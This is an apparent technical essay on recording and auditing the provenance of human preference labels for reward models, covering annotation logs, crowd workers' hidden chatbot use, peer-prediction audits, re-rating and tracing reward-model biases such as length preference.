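Raters have good reason to be wary of detailed logs. By default, the annotation tool Potato records where raters click, how long they attend to each part of the page and how far down they scroll. An optional feature logs keystrokes, pauses and the share of text that was pasted in. The tool can also rate how "suspicious" a rater's speed is, from "Normal" to "Very High", according to Potato's *Annotation History and Timestamps*.

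People whose pay depends on such a score might wait before accepting a suggestion, or reject a few good ones, to look independent, which would make the labels worse. Speed is also an unreliable sign of over-reliance, as Schroeder's experiment showed.

Much of this monitoring is unnecessary. The assistant's version, its exact output, when it appeared and whether it was assigned to be shown or hidden all come from the developer's own software and contain almost no information about the rater. The judgments, edits and times are data about the rater, but a developer can collect them without tracking the mouse or keyboard. Without keystroke logs, the developer loses one way to detect text pasted from a chatbot, though the logs would not detect a rater who reads a chatbot's verdict on a phone.

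A pseudonym such as R-0173 lets an auditor see that one person made 900 of the labels without learning who it was. The vendor can keep the list of names, and the contract can forbid using the log to set pay or dismiss people. Clock times can still reveal someone's shifts or time zone, so a public release should contain only durations. Potato warns that timestamps are personal data in most jurisdictions and advises setting a retention period before collecting them. A developer could delete the names and clock times once any disputes over pay are settled, but it may need the rest of the log for as long as anyone uses the reward model.

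Consent is another safeguard. CARE, a tool for studying how people annotate texts, asks users when they register whether it may track their behavior and records nothing if they refuse, according to CARE's *Behaviour Tracking / Statistics*. This suits volunteers in a study, but raters who need the work may not feel free to refuse. If the raters who rely most on the assistant model are also the most likely to opt out, the remaining logs will understate its influence. A project can avoid most of this problem by asking for consent only to keystroke tracking and logging the software's own output for everyone.

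A log can also affect the privacy of the people who wrote the prompts, since a critique may quote a user's medical history or home address. W3C had a similar problem when it published the history of one of its own documents, because some of the emails involved were open only to members. The published history refers to those emails by identifier and omits their contents. A label's log can likewise refer to the assistant model's output by identifier and keep the text in a store with tighter access.

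### Records lost between vendor and developer

A vendor may keep a good log but deliver a file without it. Label Studio's compact export, JSON_MIN, contains the data and the labels but leaves out the tool's own fields, including the rater's ID, the times and the model's predictions. The raw export keeps them. In the paid edition, a vendor can also export the step-by-step history, but has to select that option.

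Final decisions can also be missing. When raters disagree, a project may have a reviewer choose the final label, which is called adjudication. Potato's *Export Formats* warns that three of its common formats contain every rater's answer but not the reviewer's. The resolved labels and the reviewer's notes are in a separate export. A developer who receives only a file in one of the common formats might average scores that a reviewer had already overruled.

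Exports can also fail without anyone noticing. Until a recent fix, several of Potato's image export formats reduced every box a person drew in the browser to zero size. The automatic tests still passed because their data used a layout that the real interface never produced.

A developer can prevent most of these losses by naming the fields it needs and requiring the raw export in its contract with the vendor. It should also ask for a small trial delivery. If the developer's own staff rate 20 pairs in the vendor's interface, accepting some suggestions, rejecting others and changing a few scores, they can check the delivered log against what they did. The item identifiers must stay the same after delivery so that the developer can record its own averaging and filtering in the same history.

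When a vendor records the rating and a developer records the filtering, the combined log has two authors, and a reader may trust one more than the other. W3C provides for this with bundles, which are named sets of provenance statements that have their own recorded author and date. The vendor's and developer's accounts can be separate bundles, so that an auditor can see who made which statement if they conflict.

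Some vendors will refuse to hand over their assistant model's critiques because they consider them trade secrets. These vendors can keep the text and deliver a fingerprint of each critique, a short code that is calculated from the text and changes if anyone alters a single character. An auditor who later gets access to the critiques can recalculate the codes and check that the text matches what the vendor originally logged.

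## Auditing labels whose history was not recorded

Many auditors have no annotation log, and even a complete log would not show that a rater had asked a chatbot on a phone. Auditors then have to work from the labels alone or pay people to judge some of the pairs again.

### How many people use chatbots without saying so

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement of chatbot use among crowd workers in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. They asked workers on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for small paid tasks, to summarize medical abstracts, and did not mention chatbots in the instructions. They had trained a classifier on older summaries by people and new ones by ChatGPT and GPT-4, and it attributed about a third of the workers' summaries to a model. It flagged 55% of the summaries from workers who had copied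 and pasted text, but only 9% of the others. Because the classifier had no information about copying and pasting, this difference suggests that it was detecting real chatbot use.

Three weeks later the same team tested ways to discourage chatbot use on 720 new workers. With no discouragement, an estimated 27.6% of summaries came from a model. A direct request not to use AI lowered this to 24.0%. The request lowered it to about 16% when the team also showed the abstract as an image or disabled copy and paste. Asking workers to use their own words made no clear difference.

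Asking workers afterwards would have missed most of those who used a model. Strict signs, such as an impossibly fast time or leftover text from ChatGPT's web page, identified 31 users, but only 11 of them admitted it. Obstacles to using a model can also make the remaining users harder to find. For example, if a website blocks pasting, researchers can no longer look for pasted text. In the journal version, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, workers who admitted using a model had spent 22% less time on the task overall, but the difference was no longer statistically significant where there were obstacles.

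These figures are about writing, so they are a poor guide to how many raters consult a chatbot about preference labels today. Raters may have less to gain from help, because choosing between two answers takes a click, while writing 100 words about a medical paper is laborious. But a rater who has to read two long answers and justify the choice could save a lot of time, and chatbots are far more capable and familiar than they were in 2023. Veselovsky's team expected workers to start using models for multiple-choice questions too, if they weren't already.

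More recently, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mainly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. This figure does not measure the share of answers that came from models. It may be too low, since researchers can easily miss a chatbot's work, or too high, since people who worry about the problem were more likely to take part. Nine of the 155 reported using generative AI to fill in the survey.

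Some of the 44 researchers handled the affected answers in more than one way. About 57% excluded them, 25% set them aside for separate analysis, and 27% kept them with a flag. Six researchers (14%) kept them without any special treatment, so anyone who reuses those datasets will have no warning. When Velutharambath and colleagues asked how the researchers had spotted the chatbot use, 28 of the 44 mentioned writing style and 28 mentioned unusually fast work. Of these two signs, only speed could reveal chatbot use by a rater who just clicks on A or B, but Schroeder's raters took longer when they had a model's suggestions.

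### Bans and dismissals at data vendors

Companies that supply raters to AI developers have had the same problem. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a 404 Media article, Cox (2026) obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors who worked on improving OpenAI's models. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI, which one of them called "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off". Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as their termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

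Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that hires experts to review chatbot output. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule. Labels that a rater submitted before being removed can remain in the data, so a developer that buys labels from such a company should also ask what the company does with them.

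To detect AI use, reviewers on the OpenAI projects look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI, and very quick work. One internal document forbids them to use AI detectors, because "they are not reliable", or to tell contractors what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide. The decision therefore rests on one person's judgment of another's habits, and a contractor who isn't given reasons can hardly contest it.

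An earlier case involves Scale AI, which supplied training data to Google. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarizes documents that Inc. magazine obtained about a project that ran from March 2023 to April 2024. According to the documents, contributors submitted gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes", and supervisors were advised to check entries with ZeroGPT, a detector of AI-written text. Scale AI disputed the story and said it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. The documents are decent evidence that chatbot text was entering Scale AI's system, but not of how much reached Google.

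Prolific offers researchers an "authenticity check" for chatbot use, but Velutharambath and colleagues describe it as a tool for free-text questions. They know of no systematic comparison of chatbot use across platforms, so a buyer can compare the platforms' rules but not how well those rules work.

### Why a text detector cannot check a label

A text detector looks for statistical patterns in wording, so it can't show whether a preference label came from a chatbot if the label records only which answer the rater chose. Such a label holds one bit of information, and an "A" from a chatbot is identical to an "A" from a person. Some developers also collect written reasons, but a rater can take the verdict from a chatbot and write the reason without help. Detectors also do much worse on text that someone has paraphrased or that a person and a model wrote together, as Velutharambath and colleagues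 note in their review of earlier work.

An auditor could compare each label with a model's own verdict, but one comparison reveals very little. Suppose that one rater in ten copies a model on every pair, and that the others choose the model's preferred answer 66% of the time. If a label matches the model's verdict, the probability that a copier entered it is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.66) ≈ 0.14

so the match raises the auditor's suspicion only from 10% to 14%. Over 180 pairs the difference is much larger, because a copier would match the model on all 180 and the average other rater on about 119. An auditor therefore has a better chance of identifying raters who copy than of identifying copied labels.

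Even a very high match rate between a rater's labels and the model's verdicts does not prove that the rater copied the model. The rater may have had easy pairs, on which nearly everyone agrees with the model, or may share the model's bias toward long answers. A more informative test is whether the rater's labels contain any human judgment that the model's verdicts don't predict.

### Scoring agreement beyond a model's verdicts

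In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) developed a way to audit labels whose history was not recorded. Their method is a form of peer prediction, which scores people by how their answers relate to other people's and needs no answer key.

One existing method gives a rater credit for agreeing with another rater, called a peer, on the same question, and takes credit away when their answers to two different questions match. The deduction corrects for some answers being much more common than others. If only 5% of messages are toxic, someone who marks every message "not toxic" will agree with careful raters most of the time. But their answers will match just as often when the auditor compares two different messages, so the credit and the deduction cancel out.

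Raters who copy the same model can defeat this method, because they agree with each other on shared questions without judging anything. Zhang and colleagues therefore require the model's verdict to be the same on the different questions. For a choice between answers A and B, their method has four steps.

1. The auditor has a model judge the pairs, or a sample of them, and sorts them into those where it chose A and those where it chose B.
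2. For each pair that a rater judged, the auditor picks a random peer who judged it too, and adds a point if both chose the same answer.
3. The auditor picks another pair that the peer judged, at random from those with the same model verdict. If the peer's choice there is the same as the rater's choice on the original pair, the auditor subtracts a point.
4. The auditor averages the points within each group and then combines the two averages, weighting each by how often the model gave that verdict.

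The method subtracts the rater's agreement with peers on mismatched pairs from the rater's agreement with peers on shared pairs. For scales with more than two options, it counts two scores as agreeing if they occur on the same pair more often than chance would produce, given the model's verdict.

A rater who agrees with peers on 70% of shared pairs and 55% of mismatched ones scores 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15. If every rater chose the model's preferred answer 66% of the time, they would agree by chance about 55% of the time, since 0.66² + 0.34² is about 0.55. The other 15 points come from people responding to qualities of a particular pair that the model's verdict doesn't capture.

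A rater who copies the model chooses A on every pair where the model chose A. Peers who judge alone choose A on 66% of those pairs, so the copier agrees with them 66% of the time whether the auditor compares their labels on the same pair or on two different pairs, and the copier's score is zero. The table adds the case of two copiers and compares the method with the older one. It assumes that the model chooses A half the time and that the auditor's model gives exactly the verdicts the copiers saw.

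| Raters compared | Older method | Zhang's method |
|---|---|---|
| Two who judge alone | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15 |
| A copier and one who judges alone | 0.66 − 0.50 = 0.16 | 0.66 − 0.66 = 0 |
| Two copiers | 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50 | 1.00 − 1.00 = 0 |

Under the older method, copiers gain whenever the auditor happens to compare them with each other. In this example, their average score overtakes that of honest raters once copiers make up more than about 11% of the group. Under Zhang's method, the copiers' average score stays at zero however many there are.

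### What the method assumes

The auditor needs several raters for each pair, many pairs for each rater, and a way to tell which labels came from the same person. Public datasets may not provide this. NVIDIA's list of released data, for example, includes individual scores but no rater identifiers. An outsider could calculate the average agreement between raters across the whole dataset, but not how often any one rater agreed with the others. The average would also be too high because NVIDIA kept the three scores that agreed most.

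The method also treats human judgment as the standard, which suits preferences better than facts. If models were much better than people at a task, two people might give the same answer, different from the model's, because they had made the same mistake, and the method would count that agreement in their favor.

The auditor's model must also resemble the one the copiers used. Ideally, once the auditor knows their own model's verdict on a pair, the copiers' verdicts would add no information about what people prefer or what other copiers chose. Zhang and colleagues tested this condition with five models and found that it generally doesn't hold. Even two runs of the same model share something that a third run doesn't capture.

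A weaker condition is enough to catch simple copying. After accounting for the auditor's model verdicts, the labels of two people who judge alone must be more strongly related than those of two copiers, and more strongly than those of a copier and a person. When the auditor used the same model as one of the copiers, the two people's labels were more strongly related than the two copiers' in 99 of 100 combinations of models and datasets. The exception was GPT-4 on preference labels, where two GPT-4 runs scored 0.256 and two human raters 0.225 on a measure where zero means no remaining relationship. GPT-4 was the strongest model in the test, so the condition failed in the case that matters most for preference data.

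An auditor who doesn't know which chatbot the raters used can score each rater against several models and keep the lowest score. A rater who copies a chatbot's answers should score badly against at least one model, while a rater who judges alone should score reasonably well against all of them.

### How well it found simulated copiers

Nobody knows which raters in a real dataset used a chatbot, so Zhang and colleagues simulated cheaters in datasets including MultiPref, the Allen Institute's set of comparisons. Four people judged each pair in MultiPref, and each person judged about 180 pairs on average. The researchers replaced the labels of up to 20% of the raters with a model's verdicts. They replaced others with random answers, or with the most common answer most of the time.

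They then measured how often a randomly chosen real rater would score higher than a randomly chosen cheater. When the cheaters used GPT-4, the figure was 85% with the new method, 70% with the older method, and 68% with a standard statistical technique that estimates each rater's error rate. Guessing would give 50%. The new method's results also varied less across trials. In the worst tenth of trials, its figure was 77% or lower, while the alternatives fell below 50%, which means they ranked cheaters above real raters more often than not.

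The standard technique beat the new method when the copiers used GPT-3.5 (96% to 91%) and when they used the small model Phi-3.5 (97% to 93%). Methods that look for outliers also work well when there are few copiers, or when each one uses a different model. All five models in these tests are old, and the results may not carry over to current ones. Some of the "real" raters may also have been using chatbots, in which case the tests penalized the method for correctly giving them low scores.

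An 85% success rate is useful for judging a dataset but too low for accusing an individual rater. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters are cheaters, and both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. A cutoff low enough to catch 80 of the cheaters would also flag about 240 honest raters, so three-quarters of the people flagged would be innocent. Velutharambath and colleagues warn against punishing workers on unreliable evidence. Seven of the 44 researchers in their survey had withheld payment.

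A low score may have a cause other than AI. Another contractor told Cox that they either chose answers at random, with "zero attention", or picked the worst answer on purpose. Random choices also produce a score of about zero. In the example above, someone who always chose the answer they thought was worse would score −0.15.

### Raters who combine their own view with the model's

The weaker condition protects only against raters who, on each pair, either judge for themselves or don't judge at all. Someone who judges half the pairs alone and copies the model on the rest would score about 0.08, about half the 0.15 in the example. The condition does not protect against a rater who forms a view, reads the model's verdict and then enters some combination of the two.

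Zhang and colleagues prove this with an invented case. Two raters each consult a chatbot, and each chooses B only if both they and their chatbot prefer B. With one set of numbers that fits the proof, raters who reported their own views would agree on 90% of shared pairs and 62% of mismatched ones, for a score of 0.28. Raters who combined the two views would agree on 100% and 68%, for a score of 0.32. They score higher than honest raters because their chatbots' verdicts share something that the auditor's model does not capture.

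Combining views can also lower the score, but then the auditor can't tell why it is low. In a hypothetical example, everyone prefers the model's choice on 36% of pairs and the other answer on 4%, and people are evenly split on the remaining 60%. This produces the same 66% and 70% as before. A rater who follows the model only on the evenly split pairs would agree with peers on 70% of shared pairs and 65% of mismatched ones, and would score 0.05. A rater who judged a third of the pairs properly and clicked at random on the others would get the same score.

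Most of the assisted raters in the experiments described earlier read a model's output and then made a decision, so they would fall into this group. The method can help find people who have stopped judging, but it can't measure how much a model influenced people who still judge. Zhang and colleagues expect that catching every kind of cheating would require checking many labels against known answers, and a preference may not have a known answer.

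### Judging a random sample again

An auditor with a budget can collect new evidence through a blind re-rating, in which new raters judge randomly drawn pairs without AI assistance or access to the stored labels. The new labels show what unassisted people choose, which the auditor can't learn from the stored labels.

The new raters need supervision. If they consult the same chatbots as the original raters, the two sets of labels will agree more closely, and the dataset will appear to pass the audit. Veselovsky's results suggest that banning chatbots and adding a technical obstacle would not be enough to prevent this. Some researchers in the 2026 survey prefer a small group of in-house raters whose work they can check.

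A disagreement between a stored label and a new one is weak evidence of assistance, because raters who judge alone also disagree with each other, on 30% of pairs in the running example. If copiers had made every stored label, the new raters would disagree with 34% of them. The auditor would need a sample of more than 1,000 pairs to distinguish 34% from 30%. If only a tenth of the labels were copies, the gap would shrink to 0.4 percentage points, and the auditor would need more than 100,000 pairs.

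Carelessness increases disagreement much more than copying does. New raters would disagree with half of the labels that the original raters chose at random. A dataset in which 10% of labels were random would therefore have a disagreement rate of 32%, the same as one in which half the labels were copies. Raters can also change their minds, as the repeat judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed. New raters may also disagree because they have different backgrounds or worked from a later version of the instructions, or because the developer averaged or filtered the original labels.

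The auditor can learn more from the direction of the disagreements by running the suspected model on the sampled pairs and comparing how often the stored labels and the new labels match its output. The table continues the example.

| Stored labels | New raters disagree with | Match the model's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All from raters who judged alone | 30% | 66% |
| 10% copies | 30.4% | 69.4% |
| 10% random | 32% | 64.4% |
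| All copies | 34% | 100% |

Copying makes labels match the model more often and random clicking makes them match it less often, so the auditor can now distinguish the two. This comparison is also more sensitive. If 10% of labels are copies, the match rate rises by 3.4 points. That is about the margin of error for a sample of 1,500 pairs, so the auditor could detect the rise with a somewhat larger sample.

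Even a clear lean toward the model may not come from AI assistance. The original raters and the model may, for example, independently favor detailed answers. Bringing the original raters back would remove differences between people, but they may remember their earlier choices or have picked up the model's preferences. A holdout set labeled without assistance avoids these problems, but a developer has to set it up before the rating begins.

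Re-rating can also improve Zhang's method. If the auditor uses the supervised new raters as the peers, copiers never gain from agreeing with each other, and the failure with GPT-4 no longer matters. The method also then works on datasets with only one label per pair, provided the dataset records who rated each pair. Re-rating everyone's pairs would be expensive, but re-rating 180 pairs from one suspicious rater would take about six hours at two minutes a pair.

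### What each kind of evidence can establish

The table compares what an auditor can learn from the stored labels, from a blind re-rating, and from full logs of the kind described in the previous section.

| Question | Labels alone | Labels and re-rating | Labels and full logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which raters might be copying a known model? | A list of suspects, if several identified raters judged each pair | A more reliable list | A list of suspects, with a record of any suggestions they saw |
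| How often would new, unassisted raters choose differently? | No | Yes, within a margin of error | No |
| Which labels had assistance through the interface? | No | No | Yes |
| How far did that assistance move labels on average? | No | A rough estimate, if the new raters are comparable | Yes, with an unassisted holdout |
| Did a rater use a chatbot on another device? | No | No | No |
| Did assistance change one particular label? | No | No | No |

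An auditor who has both the log and the labels can restrict Zhang's method to the labels that the log lists as unassisted. If some raters still score near zero on those labels, the developer's own assistant model can't be the direct cause. These raters may be clicking carelessly or using a chatbot that the log did not capture. The auditor can have new raters judge their pairs first.

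## Tracing a reward model's faults to assisted labels

An audit starts from the labels, but a developer often starts with a reward model that scores long or confident answers too highly and has to work back to the cause. The raters may have preferred such answers themselves, the assistant model may have steered them toward such answers, or training may have introduced a preference that is not in the labels.

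Faults of this kind are common. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one trait. GPT-4o rewrote answers to be longer, vaguer, more flattering, more list-like or heavier in jargon, and people judged 100 pairs for each trait. The reward models' choices differed from the majority human choice on 39.4% of pairs. A reward model's strong preference is a fault only if people don't share it. People usually preferred lists too, so the rate of disagreement was lowest there, at about 15%.

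Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of the reward models' faults in 2,500 of their training pairs. Where only one answer used a list, the label favored that answer 65.5% of the time. They describe the labels as human choices, but the pairs come from Skywork's earlier dataset, which mixes human and machine labels. The analysis therefore shows that the labels are skewed, but not whether the skew came from people or machines.

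A reward model can also have preferences that did not come from its labels, because it starts out as a language model, called its base model, and keeps some of that model's leanings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on identical labels but different base models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. The Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about personal achievement, such as "success", while the Gemma-based models gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love". With 77,000 training pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but did not close. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from the others after that many. The study looked at values, but a base model could pass on a preference for long answers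 in the same way.

The three causes leave different patterns, though in practice they may be mixed.

| Cause of the fault | Unassisted labels | Labels made with suggestions | Reward models trained on the same labels from other base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' own taste | Favor long answers | Favor them about as much | Have the fault |
| Assistant model | No lean | Favor long answers | Have the fault |
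| Training | No lean | No lean | May not have it |

Only the last column can be filled in without knowing which labels were assisted.

### A term for assistance

A developer can represent the pull of a suggestion by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) + λs)))

The log-odds of choosing A (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of A to the chance of B) equal r(A) − r(B) + λs. Here s is +1 if the suggestion favors A, −1 if it favors B, and 0 if the rater saw none, and λ (lambda) measures how strongly suggestions influence the rater.

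Suppose the true gap between two answers is 0.2 and λ is 0.65. Without a suggestion, raters choose A 55% of the time. A suggestion of A raises the log-odds to 0.85 and the choice rate to 70%, while a suggestion of B lowers them to −0.45 and 39%. An ordinary reward model has no term for the suggestion, s. If every rater saw a suggestion of A, the model can fit the 70% rate only by widening the gap between its scores to 0.85, more than four times the true gap.

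Training a language model on those scores can magnify the error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* calculates the effect for an ideal case in which training reaches its optimum. An extra gap multiplies the odds of the language model writing A instead of B by exp(extra gap / penalty strength), where the penalty keeps the model close to its starting version. An extra gap of 0.65 multiplies those odds by 3.7 when the penalty strength is 0.5, and by 26 when it is 0.2. Real training stops short of the optimum, so these figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

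A mistaken suggestion affects one pair, so suggestions produce a general fault only if they follow a pattern that the reward model can learn. Suppose raters have no preference of their own between long and short answers, and the assistant suggests the longer one on 80% of pairs. With λ at 0.65, raters choose the longer answer 59% of the time, and the reward model learns to add about 0.38 to its score. If the assistant suggested the longer answer on half of the pairs, the reward model would add nothing for length, however closely raters followed the suggestions.

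The term is a simplification because it uses a single λ for every rater and every suggestion, although practiced raters may respond differently from new ones. A developer could fit a separate λ for each form of assistance, but a critique that lists faults in both answers has no obvious value of s.

A large λ also doesn't prove harm. If the suggestions alerted raters to invented facts, subtracting their effect would bring back the mistakes they had prevented.

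### Why more raters do not help

Collecting more labels, which is how developers usually deal with unreliable ones, does not correct an error caused by a suggestion that every rater sees. In the example, 100 raters who all see the suggestion choose A 70% of the time, give or take 9 points. With 10,000 raters, the margin shrinks to 0.9 points but the estimate is still 70%, so the developer becomes more certain of the wrong number.

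*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives the general form of this argument. If a condition affects a fraction f of the labels and shifts the chance of choosing A by δ, the average rate of choosing A moves by f × δ, no matter how many labels there are. In the example, δ is 15 points, so if half of the raters see the suggestion, the average rises from 55% to 62.5% and the reward model learns a reward gap of 0.51.

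Averaging doesn't remove the shift, even when each rater judges alone, because the shift is in the same direction every time. When raters' errors are also correlated, the developer gets less information than the same number of independent raters would provide. For groups of 200 raters with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide as much information as about 48 independent ones. The correlation makes estimates less precise but doesn't change the average shift.

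The paper proposes a hypothesis about strained raters and a plan for an audit. It doesn't measure an effect, and its numbers are illustrations. The arithmetic applies to anything that shifts labels in one direction, including an assistant model, but experiments have to measure the size of the shift.

Generating a separate suggestion for each rater would help a little by averaging out the assistant's random errors, but it would not remove a bias toward long answers that appears in every run.

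### When every label was assisted

A developer who knows only that 70% of assisted raters chose A can't recover the 0.2 and the 0.65, because any gap and λ that add up to 0.85 fit equally well. The raters might have ignored the suggestion (a gap of 0.85 and a λ of zero) or had no preference of their own (a gap of zero and a λ of 0.85).

More pairs don't solve the problem, because each new pair adds another unknown gap. In a dataset with two answers per prompt, the developer can pick any value of λ and find scores that fit the labels equally well. Statisticians say that such quantities are not identifiable, which means that no amount of computing can separate them using the labels alone.

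Comparisons among three answers to one prompt, A, B and C, are a partial exception. Under the formula, the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Suppose the two smaller gaps are 0.2 each and the assistant always suggests the better answer. The assisted labels then imply gaps of 0.85, 0.85 and 1.05. The first two add up to 0.65 more than the third, and this excess is λ. But the method works only if the formula describes raters exactly, and basing a repair on that assumption would be rash.

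Another approach restricts what the reward model can learn. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes reward models that score answers against a readable rubric. Such a model is less able to learn a bias that depends on something outside the rubric. The approach is less promising for length bias, because long answers tend to score well on reasonable criteria such as thoroughness.

Unassisted labels make it much simpler to separate the true gap from the suggestion's effect. If 55% of unassisted raters choose A, the true gap is 0.2, and the suggestion accounts for the remaining 0.65. An unassisted holdout provides such labels for a random sample of comparisons. Two assistants that disagree could also be used to estimate the true gap. If half of the raters see a suggestion of A and half see a suggestion of B, the log-odds of choosing A are 0.85 and −0.45, which average 0.2. This assumes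 that raters give both assistants equal weight.

After estimating λ from many pairs, the developer can train the reward model with the extra term and drop it when scoring new answers. This requires a log of the suggestion each rater saw, because a column marked "assisted" does not give the sign of s.

### Comparing labels by type of assistance

The quickest check is whether the fault is concentrated in one kind of label. OpenAI used a similar comparison on model output when its models began mentioning goblins and other creatures for no good reason. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Its responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses. A reward signal that favored creature metaphors caused the problem, and a feedback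 loop in training spread it to other modes.

OpenAI could make this comparison because it knew which personality produced each response. The equivalent for labels is to group them by form of assistance and assistant version, then count how often the labels in each group favor the longer answer.

Developers tend to offer assistance on harder items, and any other differences in those items could be mistaken for effects of the assistance. In the invented example below, assistance has no effect. Raters choose the longer answer on 50% of easy pairs and 70% of hard ones, perhaps because hard questions need fuller answers. Most of the assistance goes to hard pairs.

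| Pairs | Chose the longer answer with assistance | Chose it without |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% of 1,000 | 50% of 4,000 |
| Hard | 70% of 4,000 | 70% of 1,000 |
| All | 66% of 5,000 | 54% of 5,000 |

A developer who looked only at the bottom row would blame the assistant for a 12-point difference. Comparing assisted and unassisted pairs of the same difficulty removes the difference, provided the log records each pair's difficulty before rating. If every hard pair had assistance, there would be no unassisted hard pairs for comparison. The developer also needs to know how pairs were selected for assistance, since selecting them by topic or by the model's confidence can mislead in the same way. The audit plan in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* has this problem, because raters who have seen more distressing material may also have had different tasks.

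Random assignment avoids the difficulty. Without it, a difference between groups is a good reason to investigate further, but not to delete labels.

### Retraining without a slice

A more direct test is to remove the suspected labels, retrain the reward model and see whether the fault shrinks. Say 20,000 of 100,000 labels came from raters who saw critiques by version 1 of an assistant. The developer trains one reward model on all 100,000 labels and another on the remaining 80,000, then gives both the same pairs of long and short answers.

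Besides differing in its exposure to version 1, the second model is trained on fewer labels than the first. Christian and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer labels keep more of their base model's leanings. The second model's training data may also lack most of the hard questions. A fairer control is a third model, trained after the developer removes 20,000 other labels on similar prompts. Training each model several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

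Better still, the developer can keep the 20,000 pairs and have unassisted raters relabel them, so that only the labels change. This costs more, but relabeling a random sample of a few thousand pairs may be enough to estimate how much the labels would change before the developer pays for the rest.

Both tests need a record that covers more than the raters, because a reward model trained on the suspected labels may have later filtered or relabeled other data, as in Skywork's second stage. The assistant's preferences may then remain in labels that no assisted rater handled. The record also needs dates, because another model may start training before the fault is found. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes removing the faulty reward signal and filtering creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training when the company found the cause, and employees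 testing that model immediately noticed its tendency to mention goblins.

### Finding the labels that matter most

Retraining tests one group of labels at a time. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate each label's effect on the reward model without retraining. "Influence" here means that effect, not the effect of assistance on a label.

The developer first collects a small validation set of pairs with trustworthy labels. The method then estimates how the reward model's error on that set would change if one training label counted slightly more:

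influence of a label = −g(validation) · H⁻¹ · g(label)

Each g is a gradient, a list of numbers that describes how the error on those labels changes when the model's parameters change slightly. H describes the curvature of the training error, and its inverse converts one label's gradient into a change in the parameters. A positive result means the label makes the reward model worse on the validation set.

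Calculating each pair's influence exactly is impractical for large models. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used an approximation that took about 11 hours to prepare 100,000 pairs and another 92 seconds to calculate their influence. To test it, they took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset, and reversed 6.56% of the labels so that they favored the longer answer. Their validation set contained pairs in which the better answer was concise. The method ranked a reversed label as more harmful than an unchanged one 80% of the time, and 71% of the time in a similar test with flattering answers. Guessing would give 50%.

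They also applied the method to the original labels. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 labels it ranked as most harmful to be wrong, compared with 13 in a random 100. But they judged 38 to be correct and 15 to be ties, so deleting every label on such a list would also remove many correct ones.

This method can rank the labels without provenance, but explaining the ranking requires it. If version 1 of the assistant accounts for 20% of all labels but 40% of the most harmful ones, the developer has reason to investigate that version. The caution about harder items also applies here. Because the method estimates the effect of a tiny change in the weight of one label, adding up the estimates for 20,000 labels can't replace removing them and training again.

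The validation labels should come from raters who did not see the assistant used for the training labels. Otherwise, the method will rate labels that followed the assistant as helpful and those that went against it as harmful. In Min's experiments, as few as 50 validation pairs were enough, so a developer could have supervised, unassisted raters judge them carefully. The validation pairs also have to resemble the training data. When they came from another dataset, the success rate for length fell from 80% to 62%.

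Simpler checks have the same weakness. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) flags labels that disagree with a model's scores, which can catch careless clicks. But if the scoring model and the assistant both favor long answers, the check will also flag labels from raters who rejected a bad suggestion.

### Describing what the labels reward

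The methods described so far require the developer to have a fault in mind. Other methods search for patterns and describe them in words. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on each of seven preference datasets to find 32 recurring differences between paired answers. GPT-5 described each difference, and a regression estimated how much that difference changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

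In HH-RLHF, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 percentage points less often. Anthropic released that dataset months before ChatGPT appeared, so its raters can't have used it. A preference for confident answers in newer labels is therefore weak evidence that an assistant model influenced them.

The same goes for length. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured how closely different judges' choices in the Allen Institute's MultiPref dataset followed particular traits. On their scale, 0 means no relation and 1 means the judge always picks the answer with more of the trait.

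| Trait of the answer | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30–0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More formal language | 0.10–0.11 | 0.12–0.13 | 0.17 |

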